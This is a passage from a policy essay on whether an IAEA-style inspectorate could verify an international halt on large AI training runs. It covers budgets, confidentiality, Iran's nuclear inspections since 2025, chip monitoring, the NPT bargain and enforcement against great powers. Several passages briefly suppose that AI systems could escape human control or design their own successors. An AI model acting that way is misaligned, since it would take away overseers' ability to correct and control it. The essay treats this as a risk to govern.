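The November agreement would charge only the members of the Executive Council. Each would be paying to learn what its rival was doing, so it would have a stronger motive to pay than most IAEA members have. The arrangement would also spare small countries the cost of monitoring, which MIRI expects them to worry about. But if the two powers split the bill equally, a late payment by either would delay half of the income.

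The organization would need a large reserve for this reason. The EU (2026) supports raising the IAEA's reserve to one-twelfth of its regular budget, or about a month's spending. A halt organization would be safer with a full year's budget in reserve before the agreement took effect, because a developer with 10,000 unwatched chips could complete a prohibited run in three days. States could also charge data-centre owners an annual fee for each registered chip. A fee of about $200 on each of four million H100s would cover the €700 million.

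### Would AI disputes damage nuclear inspections?

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors are already having difficulty in Iran. In June 2026, the agency's Director General told the Board that inspectors had not had access for almost a year to the Iranian sites attacked in June 2025, and had therefore lost track of 440 kg of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). The agency stopped all field inspections in Iran in February 2026 because of the war, and by June had resumed them only at the Bushehr power plant.

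A dispute over AI could turn a major power against the whole IAEA. A political quarrel had that effect in September 1982, when the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States walked out, withheld money and suspended its participation for several months. Washington might react more strongly if the Board accused it of a secret training run. If it withdrew, the IAEA would lose its largest contributor and much of the technical help and intelligence that its nuclear inspectors use.

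Governments could also trade votes on AI for votes on nuclear issues. A Board member might be lenient about Iran's uranium in return for China's support on AI, or the reverse. Even without an explicit bargain, the Director General would have to consider how a harsh AI report might affect access to nuclear sites.

If the IAEA handled both nuclear and AI verification, a state that expelled AI inspectors would damage its standing in a body it also needs for nuclear trade and cooperation. That could deter expulsions, but the pressure would work best on small countries. The United States and China have large nuclear industries of their own, and the IAEA needs their money much more than they need its help.

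A separate organization would duplicate some of the IAEA's administration. The IAEA's programme for policy, management and administration costs €94.6 million in 2026, and duplicating all of it would add about a seventh to an inspection budget of €700 million. Sharing the IAEA's nuclear laboratories would save little, because they could not be used to check chips or repeat training runs. Delay is a stronger objection, because a new organization has to find offices, write staff rules and set up a payroll before it can inspect anything. Founders could start that work while governments were still ratifying the treaty, as the test-ban organization's Preparatory Commission did.

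On these figures, the savings look too small to justify exposing nuclear inspections to a dispute between the two largest contributors. That might change if both countries asked the IAEA to do the work and paid in advance, but either could still change its mind after an unwelcome report.

### How would each body keep secrets?

Companies would want to protect their training methods, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model). Armed forces would also want to hide what they use AI for. An AI halt could not simply exempt military data centres, since inspectors would be looking for secret government projects, among other things.

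The IAEA has only limited experience with that problem, because the nuclear-weapon states let it inspect only civilian sites they choose. But between 1996 and 2002 it worked with the United States and Russia on ways to check plutonium from weapons without learning the weapons' design. In the prototypes, a detector measured the material inside a closed system, and inspectors saw only a light that showed whether the material met an agreed standard. The two countries never put the system into regular use. A similar device for AI could examine a computer's records and report only whether a training run had stayed below the threshold, but each side would have to be certain that the other had not tampered with the device.

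The IAEA's weak point is keeping its findings confidential after an inspection. Its Director General reports to a Board of 35 governments, and confidential reports on Iran regularly reach news agencies within hours. Nuclear inspectors can usually describe a violation without revealing a company's valuable secrets, but the evidence of an AI violation might be the training code itself, so a leaked report could expose it.

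MIRI's first draft would give its agency supervised access to training data, with a log of who saw what and safeguards against copying. The agency would share information about a declared run only if the run broke the treaty, and only as much as the parties needed to judge the violation. But developers would have to hand over copies of a model on request, including the finished version. The agency could build up a large collection of models from many countries, and spies would try to steal it. A theft would do limited damage because these would be new models below the prohibited size, and the most powerful models from before the halt would remain with their owners.

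Under the November agreement, more of the checking would happen at the developer's own site, where staff could review the data in person. The agreement's technical body could test models secretly and publish summaries. The Director-General could release the details only if necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

However, inspectors from both powers would have to approve the larger permitted runs on site, so an American company would have to admit officials from the country most likely to want its secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that verification risks leaking sensitive information and count this as a drawback of the plan. International inspectors would be less threatening to the host, but the rival power would have to trust their reports.

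Intelligence agencies are also reluctant to tell an international body how they found a hidden site, because its staff may include their rivals' citizens. The November agreement has an advantage here, because each power can act on its own intelligence without first sharing it. But smaller countries would have less reason to believe an accusation if they could not see the evidence, so the technical body would have to earn their trust by independently checking what it could.

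### Which mixtures could work?

States could found a new organization in Vienna and let it buy support from the IAEA. The agency already sells small services, and in 2026 it expects about €1.1 million from medical services for others, €370,000 from printing and €220,000 from laboratory work. A halt organization could use the same kind of contract for office services, introductory training and the design and testing of seals and cameras, but it would need its own chip laboratory and secure computers for training records. The contract would have to require payment in advance, because the IAEA has no spare money to lend.

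This arrangement would keep AI disputes away from the Board, which would approve the contract but never see a finding about a data centre. The IAEA's staff should not handle evidence from AI inspections either, because an accused country could then still blame the agency. For example, testing a seal before inspectors use it is safer than examining a broken one afterwards.

Another mixture would combine MIRI's two drafts. The United States and China could inspect each other directly, with a few international observers, while international staff inspected everyone else. All parties could vote on the budget and on rules for smaller countries, and the two leading powers could keep a veto over changes to the compute thresholds. Both powers would have to give up their vetoes over challenge inspections, perhaps by adopting the rule in the chemical weapons treaty. This rule would require a larger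 Council, because the accused country would always have half the votes in a Council of two.

Taiwan could have a separate agreement with the new organization and the United States. Inspectors from countries acceptable to both Taipei and Beijing would count the chips at the factory gates and report the totals to all parties. China would learn how many chips TSMC produced and who bought them, but its officials would not enter the factories.

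## Does the nuclear comparison hold?

The nuclear comparison is a fairly good guide to what inspectors could check, but a poor guide to why the leading powers would let them in. The NPT allowed the strongest states to keep their weapons and required inspections of everyone else, whereas an AI halt would have to begin with the strongest states.

Supporters of an IAEA for AI rarely set out their whole argument, but it seems to rest on four premises:

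1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Building it takes a scarce physical input that inspectors can find and count.
3. States will accept inspection if they get something in return.
4. Inspection will then prevent the catastrophe.

Without a serious danger, there would be no reason for a halt. If one of the other premises is false, a halt might still be worth trying, but the IAEA's history would help less in designing it.

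### Do states agree that AI is dangerous?

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that nobody had yet established a credible way for AI to destroy the world. Stewart concluded from nuclear history that states act together only once they agree that a threat is real and agree on what it is. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk. They worried that fear of such a risk was drawing attention from harm that AI already does, for example to ethnic minorities.

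Both articles date from June 2023, and the evidence has changed since. Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that governments at the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, recognized the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic harm". In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which reports that one of the company's models found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. It also warns that people could lose control of AI systems that design their own successors. Stewart's objection still has some force, because the main reason for a halt is the danger that AI could escape human control altogether, and the evidence for that is less direct than the evidence that AI can help attackers.

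But the critics overstate how quickly states agreed about nuclear weapons. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the bomb from spreading. Several important figures of the early nuclear age believed they could not prevent its spread. Governments took more than a decade after the war to create the IAEA and did not open the NPT for signature until 1968.

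Everyone could see what a nuclear bomb did in 1945, but that proof of the danger was not enough to halt the development of nuclear weapons. Firmer evidence about AI might not produce a halt either, unless the leading powers also concluded that stopping was in their own interest.

### Is there an AI equivalent of plutonium?

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Afina and Lewis argue that AI has no such bottleneck, because it is essentially software and companies increasingly design it for mass use. They think AI would be difficult, if not impossible, to contain.

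Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a more detailed case against the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel". A cartel works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn doubt that this is true of chips. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced NVIDIA chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

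Belfield replies that a trained model may be intangible but the process of training it is not. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, but only one to three for many steps in the AI supply chain. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also thinks chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear supplies.

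The two sides are partly discussing different policies. Horowitz and Kahn give good reasons to doubt that the United States and its allies can keep advanced chips from China indefinitely. But China would be a party to a halt, so inspectors would visit Chinese chip factories too, and it would matter less which country led the industry. Smuggling would remain a problem, because chips that disappeared before the halt began might never enter the register.

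A company can also release a model to any number of people and still have it, whereas a state that gives away plutonium has less of it. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, support controls on compute but accept that the risk of models spreading this way has no direct nuclear parallel.

Horowitz and Kahn add that even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They accept that superintelligence might be an exception, but call it an "ambiguous and unproven concept". If they are right, there is no obvious point at which a larger training run becomes dangerous, and any compute threshold is a compromise.

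The nuclear limits are compromises too. Röhrlich notes that most proliferation crises arose because states disagreed about where peaceful use ended. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to about 4.5% for a power plant or to 90% for a bomb, and governments have argued for decades about how far Iran may enrich it. A halt organization could function with a somewhat arbitrary threshold, as long as the leading powers had agreed on it.

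### What did states get in return for inspection?

Governments did not originally set up the IAEA as an inspectorate to stop the bomb. The United States had proposed something much closer to that in 1946. Its Baruch Plan would have given an international authority control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's review, conclude that the Soviets saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

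President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953 was mainly an offer to share civilian technology. Davenport (2022), in a review of Röhrlich's book *Inspectors for Peace*, points out that the speech did not mention safeguards. Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give nuclear material to a common stockpile for peaceful use. He hoped this would leave the Soviet Union with less material for weapons.

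The United States later gave up on the stockpile, but negotiators had realized that countries might divert the material they received. They added safeguards without a clear idea of how these would work. The agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection in 1962.

Developing countries joined the IAEA largely for the reactors, training and other help. Many saw inspections as a way for the great powers to limit their access to the technology. According to Reyes (2024), in another review of *Inspectors for Peace*, the IAEA's founders had neither envisioned nor ruled out a worldwide role for it in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The NPT later gave the agency that role, but the agency took no part in writing the treaty. Diplomats negotiated it in Geneva, where the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to the other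 states.

Under the NPT, the five recognized nuclear powers could keep their weapons. The other parties promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations with no deadline, and more than half a century later the five still have their weapons.

The treaty therefore required little of the states that did most to write it. They did not have to stop making weapons or open their weapons factories to inspectors, and they gained a way to check everyone else.

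Civilian technology was also a risky reward. Reyes cites Röhrlich's point that countries receiving nuclear assistance have been more likely to pursue weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied and the IAEA had no right to inspect. Two IAEA inspectors were in India on the day of the test, and one of them, Dimitri Perricos, learned of it from the newspapers at his hotel.

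A halt organization that rewarded smaller countries with chips could run a similar risk. Offering them access to permitted models over a network would be safer, because they would gain the benefits without acquiring more computing power.

### What would the leading powers get from a halt?

The NPT's bargain does not work for an AI halt. The United States and China would have to stop their own largest training runs before other countries had much to give up. They could not exempt themselves, because the systems the halt is meant to prevent would most likely come from them.

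This makes a halt more like the Baruch Plan than the NPT. Both would impose the same ban on the leader and its rivals, and both could preserve the leader's advantage. The Baruch Plan would have left the Americans as the only ones who knew how to make a bomb. A halt would leave American companies with their existing models. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, judges that the United States appears to be ahead. Chinese leaders might therefore object to stopping while they are behind.

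There are two reasons to be a little more hopeful than in 1946. China already has advanced AI developers, whereas the Soviet Union did not yet have a bomb. The American lead in AI may also be temporary, so the United States would gain too if China stopped. A halt is probably easiest to negotiate when the two countries are close in AI capability and neither is confident of winning.

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Davenport finds that this shared interest, especially after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, was critical to stronger inspections. The shared interest lasted through some of the worst years of the Cold War. But the superpowers were cooperating to restrain other countries, which is easier than accepting limits on themselves.

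Each leading power would gain mainly the other's restraint from a halt, and the value of that restraint depends on how its leaders judge the risks and benefits of superintelligence. If they thought building it would probably kill everyone, they would see little loss in stopping and would want inspectors mainly to guard against a reckless rival. But a country that expected to build it first, and thought the risk small and the benefits enormous, would not find a halt attractive even with perfect inspections. No inspectorate could settle that disagreement, though independent tests of AI models might narrow it.

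Private companies make the political problem harder. In the 1950s governments controlled most of the dangerous nuclear technology, so any limits they agreed to would mostly apply to themselves. A government that joined an AI halt would have to restrain some of its most valuable companies.

AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology. Horowitz and Kahn contrast it with nuclear power, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Under a halt, countries would give up whatever better models could have done for medicine, industry and defence. The NPT required no comparable sacrifice, because it protected the civilian uses of nuclear technology.

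Some developers may nevertheless be willing to slow down or pause. Anthropic expects that it would if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is encouraging, but the company has not had to give anything up so far, because no system exists that could verify a pause. Goldstein adds that Anthropic's discussion never uses the word "China", although no global pause could work without that country. Goldstein thinks Beijing has shown some interest in safeguards, but largely to reduce the American lead.

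A halt might be easier to defend than the NPT in one respect, because a compute threshold could apply to everyone. India and others have long complained that the NPT divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots. The halt's advantage would shrink if the two leading powers reserved vetoes for themselves, as MIRI's current draft proposes.

### How well have inspectors prevented violations?

According to Davenport, reports that the United States commissioned in the 1940s, before the IAEA existed, warned that on-site inspections alone could not stop proliferation and that violators would have to be punished swiftly. The United States moved away from both recommendations when it negotiated the IAEA's safeguards.

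Judgments of the IAEA's record differ widely. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, argued in 2023 that the IAEA model had already failed. Belfield replies that the agency has been remarkably successful, according to most assessments. Even Afina and Lewis, who reject the comparison with AI, call its safeguards "extraordinarily successful", apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. They also credit it with helping to reverse nearly every violation it discovered, except North Korea's.

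Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. Inspectors deserve some of the credit, along with military alliances and export controls.

But an AI halt would have to fail less often than the nuclear regime has. The nuclear regime survived when North Korea built a bomb, because other countries could deter it from using one. People who favour a halt think that a single superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, so they would count a system that stopped nine violators out of ten as a failure.

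Wasil examines how governments responded to violations in Iran, Syria and Russia. Iran built nuclear facilities in secret until Iranian opponents of the government revealed them in 2002. IAEA inspectors investigated, and the agency's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions, and negotiations eventually produced the 2015 deal, under which Iran reduced its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections. This is roughly how the system is meant to work, although it took 13 years.

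The deal began to collapse in 2018, when the United States withdrew and reimposed sanctions. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits, but the first Trump administration thought those limits too weak. Iran began to exceed them the following year. Accurate reports of compliance could not preserve the agreement after one of its main parties decided to leave.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but it kept some weapons and used them. Members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia, which has a veto in the UN Security Council, protected Syria from stronger measures.

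In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council and faced American sanctions. But by that November, when Wasil was writing, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation. Of the three cases, this is the most relevant to an AI halt because the accused was a great power.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the Board found against Iran for the first time in almost two decades, according to *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations* (Jones, 2025). Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in.

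Brundage, writing during the attacks, observed that nobody seriously doubted the inspectors' main conclusions and that the bombing was happening anyway. Governments still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Brundage calls this a "last mile" problem, since inspectors can measure large-scale enrichment much more easily than establish a government's intentions. Brundage thinks AI inspectors could probably monitor the ten largest data centres, but would find it much harder to monitor the largest thousand or notice that a company had disabled an important safety feature.

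Time would also be a problem. The 2015 deal was meant to give governments about a year to respond to a violation before Iran had enough material for a bomb. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system could take months, but others might take only hours or minutes. That is another reason to monitor large clusters continuously.

Inspectors still have not returned to the Iranian sites that Israel and the United States bombed. In November 2025 the IAEA's Board urged Iran to cooperate fully, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

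In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But an Iranian diplomat soon ruled out access to the bombed sites before a final agreement and an end to sanctions, according to Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026).

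By November Iran was refusing even to discuss the return of monitoring while it was under threat of attack. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report on the dispute. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but they had been unable to verify Iran's stock for well over a year. They also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had told them about in June 2025 and which they had planned to visit on the day the attacks began.

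On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspections (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect (Press TV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). The Western powers have a good legal argument, since Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force. But the attacks gave Iran a motive to keep its remaining material hidden.

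An AI halt could face the same problem. MIRI's current draft permits military attacks in extreme cases, and its register of large clusters would also be a list of targets. A government that feared attack would therefore have a reason to leave some clusters out. After a strike, inspectors could lose track of the surviving chips, as they did with Iran's uranium.

### Which failures could a new organization avoid?

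It helps to separate cases in which inspectors missed a violation from those in which governments knew enough but did not stop it.

| Case | Did inspectors detect the problem? | What happened next? | Could a new organization do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | No | Inspectors found the programme after the Gulf War | Yes, with wider access |
| Iran before 2002 | No, Iranian opposition figures revealed it | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal | Yes, with wider access |
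| North Korea, 1992–93 | Yes | North Korea refused access and later tested a bomb | Probably not |
| Syria, chemical weapons | Yes, after attacks | Syria lost some rights, but Russia blocked stronger measures | Only if Syria's ally had no veto |
| Russia, chemical weapons | No official investigation by late 2024 | American sanctions | Probably not |
| Iran since June 2025 | Inspectors knew the size of the uranium stock until the attacks | War and loss of access | Probably not |

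A new organization could avoid some failures of detection because its treaty could let inspectors look for undeclared sites from the beginning. The IAEA had to wait until the 1997 Additional Protocol for that authority. But the advantage comes from the treaty, so states could give IAEA inspectors the same rights in an AI treaty if the agency could lawfully accept the work.

Faster detection would also matter for AI. In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared Iranian sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. That finding is still useful two decades later because uranium lasts. In that time, AI developers could have trained a prohibited model and many successors.

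Failures to act are harder to avoid, because they come from the interests of powerful states. A new treaty could keep AI cases away from the Security Council, where Russia protected Syria. It could also fix some penalties in advance, such as requiring chip manufacturers to stop supplying any country that refuses an inspection for more than a week. This would remove one opportunity for delay and probably work well against a small country that must import its chips.

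It would work less well against the United States or China. If either cheated, the other's most effective response would be to resume training, which would end the halt. Fear of that outcome might deter both from cheating, much as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack. Inspectors would help by showing each side that the other had not cheated, but they could not force a violator to stop.

Nuclear history offers little evidence about such a case, which is the most important confrontation a halt organization might face. North Korea, Iraq and Iran were all much weaker than the states that wanted to restrain them, and Reyes describes the IAEA as designed never to hold the nuclear powers to account.

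### Is there time to build trust?

Anthropic argues that the world has verified limits on other complex technologies, as in the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. But it says these regimes "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust", and adds, "We don't have that long." It also thinks training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever kept training in secret could take over the lead.

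The treaty itself took less time than this suggests. The two governments began talks in 1981, signed in December 1987 and started inspections the following July. But they had been watching each other's missiles by satellite since the 1960s and negotiating limits on them since 1969. Without that experience, they might have needed much longer.

The IAEA's history is similar. Governments created it less than four years after Eisenhower's speech, despite the Suez crisis and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. Its inspectors got wider access only 40 years later, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. States can found an organization quickly if they want one, but they may take decades to learn what its inspectors need.

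This could be an argument for the IAEA, since it has already spent those decades. But it learned how to inspect nuclear sites, and much of what it learned is now public, so anyone designing a new treaty can use it. Governments that trust its nuclear measurements would not automatically trust its judgment of a training run. The United States and China would also have to trust each other enough to begin, and neither the IAEA nor a new organization would provide that trust.

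A halt also raises the question of when to end it, which the NPT avoids. Anthropic points out that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. The NPT's parties extended it indefinitely in 1995, so inspectors never have to judge whether the world is ready for more countries to have the bomb. Wasil expects restrictions on advanced AI to give safety researchers perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years. Someone would then have to decide whether their research had succeeded, and nuclear inspectors have no experience making that kind of decision.

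### What does the comparison support?

Hatz finds that most analyses of an IAEA for AI stress its limitations, and that many researchers advise against copying any single institution. But Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful where the two technologies differ. A policy that worked for uranium may fail for AI, and finding out why is instructive. The Baruch Plan also shows that governments have seriously discussed giving up control of a powerful technology, though they did not do it.

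The comparison gives reasonable support for copying the parts of the IAEA that deal with physical inputs. Chips resemble nuclear material closely enough for states to declare them and for inspectors to check those declarations, look for undeclared sites and report discrepancies. The IAEA's failures also show that the treaty must include access to undeclared sites from the start.

The case for copying the political arrangements is much weaker. An exemption for the leading powers would defeat the purpose of a halt, and referral to the Security Council would let the most likely violators veto their own punishment. The NPT rewarded ordinary members mainly with civilian technology, but that would not persuade the United States or China to stop. A more likely model for them is the treaties that limited American and Soviet weapons, in which each side accepted restraint because the other did.

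None of this shows that the IAEA itself should verify AI. If chips resemble uranium, inspectors can use similar methods, but they need not work for the same agency. Chemical inspectors also check declarations and visit factories, and they work for a separate agency. Supporters of expanding the IAEA's mandate would need another argument, such as that it would save time or money, or evidence that the United States and China would trust the IAEA more than a body they had designed for the purpose.
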